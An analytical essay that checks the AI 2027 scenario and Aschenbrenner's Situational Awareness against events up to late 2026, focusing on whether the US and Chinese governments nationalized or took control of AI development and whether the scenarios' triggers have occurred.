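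In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project concluded that "China Wakes Up", the scenario's chapter for mid-2026, had not happened. Its forecasters say they aren't China experts, but they think they would probably have heard if the Communist Party had consolidated the country's AI projects and made compute a top priority. That inference is fair for a merger, which would move people and chips, but weaker for the first stage, in which companies only exchange ideas.

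The scenario was much more accurate about China's starting position. Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones on an index of benchmark scores, compared with six months in the scenario, and the AI Futures Project still considers 12 percent a reasonable estimate of China's share of world compute. China's leaders therefore faced roughly the weakness that leads them to nationalize in the scenario, but as far as outsiders can tell, they didn't. This makes the failed forecast more informative than one that only got a date wrong.

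The Pentagon awarded its AI contracts more than a year earlier than the scenario assumed. But it hired four competing companies and later excluded one of them, whereas in the scenario it works more and more closely with a single leading company.

### The same scenario at three-quarters speed

A forecast can also miss its date because everything is happening more slowly than predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. On a common coding test, the best model scored 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the forecast of 85 percent.

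The result depends on how one averages. A simple mean of the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern compute, and the forecasters didn't want compute to dominate the score. By the second-quarter update, their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, which may explain part of the rise.

If politics had slowed down as much as technology, each step in the scenario would come later by the same factor. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so at 75 percent of the pace:

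New date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the scenario's date ÷ 0.75)

| Step | Date in the scenario | Date at 75 percent of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| China begins nationalization | Mid-2026 | December 2026 |
| China steals Agent-2; the president has already deferred nationalization | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| The White House plans to seize competitors' data centers | August 2027 | May 2028 |
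| Officials join the Oversight Committee | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| The American merger (slowdown ending only) | November 2027 | September 2028 |

On this schedule, China's predicted nationalization is only now due. The adjustment is generous, though, because political steps don't seem to follow the pace of technology very closely. The Pentagon signed its contracts early even though the technology was running late.

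### Aschenbrenner's window has just opened

Aschenbrenner expected The Project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". Its absence in December 2026 is therefore very weak evidence against him. Suppose someone gave The Project an even chance of starting by the end of 2028, and thought that if it did start, there was a 10 percent chance it would have begun by now. Seeing no project so far should lower their estimate only from 50 to about 47 percent:

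(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

Critics who have graded Aschenbrenner's essays mostly agree that he did better on technology than on politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found substantial support for his forecasts about computing and energy. Aschenbrenner foresaw that models would improve by thinking for longer before they answered, that electricity would limit the American buildout, and that natural gas would supply much of the power. But he also expected the AI companies to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and democracies to form a coalition, and none of this had happened. Dubach calls the verdict on the political forecasts provisional because some of their deadlines are in 2028 or later.

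The US government has gone against Aschenbrenner's expectations on two points. He thought it would tighten export controls, but it loosened them. He also asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to an Emirati company and a Saudi one. A government that saw AGI as the next atomic bomb would probably have been more reluctant. Dubach overstates the government's role by describing Stargate as in effect a national security partnership, since the government isn't a party to it.

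Other assessments reach similar results with weaker methods. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the forecasts against evidence from March 2026. Claude found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of schedule and the government's response was behind. In June, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three forecasts on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Its writer warns that AI probably generated over 30 percent of the text.

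It marks as wrong the forecast that open-source models would fade. This matters for The Project because Aschenbrenner wanted a secure site partly to keep American methods and weights away from China. If models that anyone can download stay a few months behind the best secret ones, such a site protects a much shorter lead. Dubach makes the related point that governments could control the atomic bomb because they could control uranium and plutonium, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without limit.

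There are early signs of the debate about a Manhattan Project for AGI that Aschenbrenner expected in 2026 or 2027. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that in June 2026 the president seemed open to partial government ownership of AI companies and spoke warmly of a "partnership in this revolution". He is not known to have followed up with a plan to buy shares in a frontier developer. His remarks show that public ownership is no longer a fringe idea in Washington, though a share of the profits is much less than control of the research.

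### Have the triggers occurred?

Both forecasts tie government action to events, so the events are a better test than the calendar.

Revenue has grown about as fast as either forecast required. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), counts $100 billion of combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. At least one of them must have had $50 billion or more, and the leading company in *AI 2027* reaches $55 billion by the end of 2026. Aschenbrenner forecast more than $100 billion a year for "big tech companies". The industry has passed that figure, though perhaps no single company has. In both forecasts, high revenue makes people take AI seriously, but no government takes over because of revenue alone.

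The automation of skilled work has come less far. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that public models reach up to 27 hours and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. To keep up with one central version of the *AI 2027* forecast, models would need to handle tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026:

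log₂(120 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.15 doublings, and 2.15 × 3.6 months ≈ 8 months

That would put actual progress about eight months behind the forecast. The true gap is probably larger, because the forecast assumed an 80 percent success rate. The comparison is rough because METR now uses new, harder tasks.

AI research is the work that matters most in *AI 2027*. The White House in the scenario reacts strongly only in August 2027, when AI makes that research about 25 times as fast. Real speedups seem to be far smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times about seven months earlier. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo himself estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast, and research as a whole speeds up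 less than coding because experiments still have to wait for computers.

The AI Futures Project extrapolates from such numbers to the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo assumes that this requires a 20-fold coding speedup, and that the speedup minus one doubles every five months:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

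Counting from mid-2026 puts the estimate at spring 2028. It depends heavily on the doubling time, which Anthropic's surveys suggest could be closer to three and a half months. With either doubling time, the event that shakes the White House in *AI 2027* has not happened yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved models into higher risk categories for biological weapons. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project thought models were very good at helping people hack, though it was unclear how well they could hack alone. Officials responded by seeking early access to new models and more money for the intelligence agencies' AI work, and the National Security Agency reportedly deployed Anthropic's Mythos. This resembles the government's early steps in *AI 2027*, but Aschenbrenner expected a "genuinely terrifying" demonstration to prompt a stronger response.

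No theft of a leading American model's weights appears to be publicly known, though a company might keep one secret. Developers haven't made theft impossible. In the scenario, the leading company can resist professional criminals and disloyal employees by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that standard. A reader of *How did Leopold do?* suggests that China may have had less reason to steal weights because training on the outputs of American models is cheaper and easier.

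Agreement that AGI is near is harder to measure. Executives and presidents now use the word "superintelligence" in public, and Trump and six companies signed an accord about it. But the AI Futures Project says its biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI, because the survey it chose as a measure shows no increase. Its forecasters suspect they picked a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago.

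### Did the scenarios overstate the government's response?

The case that they did is short:

1. The scenarios have governments take control as AI becomes more capable and more alarming.
2. AI has passed some of the thresholds.
3. Neither government has taken control.
4. Therefore the scenarios overstated how strongly governments would respond.

How well the forecasts can be compared with events depends on which thresholds AI has passed. In the United States, AI has mostly passed the easy ones, such as revenue and useful hacking skills, and *AI 2027* has the government respond to those with contracts. As far as is known, AI research hasn't been automated and no model's weights have been stolen, so American restraint so far is close to what Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted. If anything, they underestimated Washington's willingness to threaten a developer before those events, as the dispute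 with Anthropic showed.

The argument is much stronger for China. The trigger there was a lag of about six months and a shortage of compute, and both are real. Beijing could have eased the shortage when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, but it hesitated, partly to protect Huawei. Another reader of *How did Leopold do?* sees this as a government treating AI chips as a normal industry. China's leaders may not be frightened yet, since a lag doesn't cause fear by itself. But then the scenario was still wrong about the state, because it was wrong about how those leaders would see their position.

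Aschenbrenner can reply that governments react late and then all at once, and the history he cites supports him. In March 1941 the British government concluded that an atomic bomb was inevitable, but the American committee responsible ignored its report for months, and the full American effort began only that December. A nine-month delay, even with an ally's findings, suggests that a year of little government action proves little. But this defense can excuse any amount of inaction until the deadline passes. It also doesn't defend the Chinese half of *AI 2027*, which forecast that the state would act before AI could automate research.

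Another, simpler explanation for Washington's restraint is that private money made part of The Project unnecessary. Aschenbrenner thought Congress would have to be involved because the effort would cost trillions. Companies have since raised hundreds of billions of dollars a year by themselves, so a president who wants American AI to grow quickly can mostly help with permits and land. This is a good reason to doubt his forecast about Congress. It matters less for *AI 2027*, which already assumed private funding. It also doesn't affect Aschenbrenner's other reasons for state control, because investors can't protect a data center from Chinese intelligence or decide who should command a superintelligence.

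The technology forecast could also fail before anyone can test the political one. Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has advanced quickly since then, but if it stalled before it could automate research, the US government's inaction would be little evidence of how it would handle a real emergency.

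On the evidence so far, *AI 2027* probably overstated China's response, and Aschenbrenner probably overstated how much public money the United States would need. It is too early to tell whether he overstated Washington's willingness to take command, because the events he thought would force the decision have only partly happened.

### What the forecasters now think about governments

The AI 2027 team has revised its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and later slipped to about 2030, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with another member of the team. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By July 2026, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's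 (2026) summary of an interview with him.

These revisions show almost nothing about his view of governments. The team had implied that its dates allowed for government action that slowed AI down, but some members had been assuming the opposite. Since the second-quarter update, all the team's forecasts have described what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. In the update, the team admits that it was wrong about China but doesn't give a new forecast of what the US government will do.

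The scenario puts its leading company three to nine months ahead of American competitors, but the AI Futures Project now estimates the real lead at up to two months. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, and that by the time they published, changing this would have required too much rewriting. A close race makes the merger in the slowdown ending harder to imagine, because the president would have no obvious company to give the computers to. But Lifland points out that government support could decide the winner, since a favored company could probably crush competitors whose models were nearly as good.

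Lifland also confirmed that the team had tried to write the most likely course for government involvement. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, in which the United States and China agree to the team's proposed delay in superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US government in that story realizes in the late 2020s that it has no control over AI while the race continues. The team puts the chance of such a plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. That estimate covers one kind of agreement, so it can't be used as the chance of a government takeover.

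Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match the rules. He suggests, for example, requiring developers to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. He expects such limits to slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American work.
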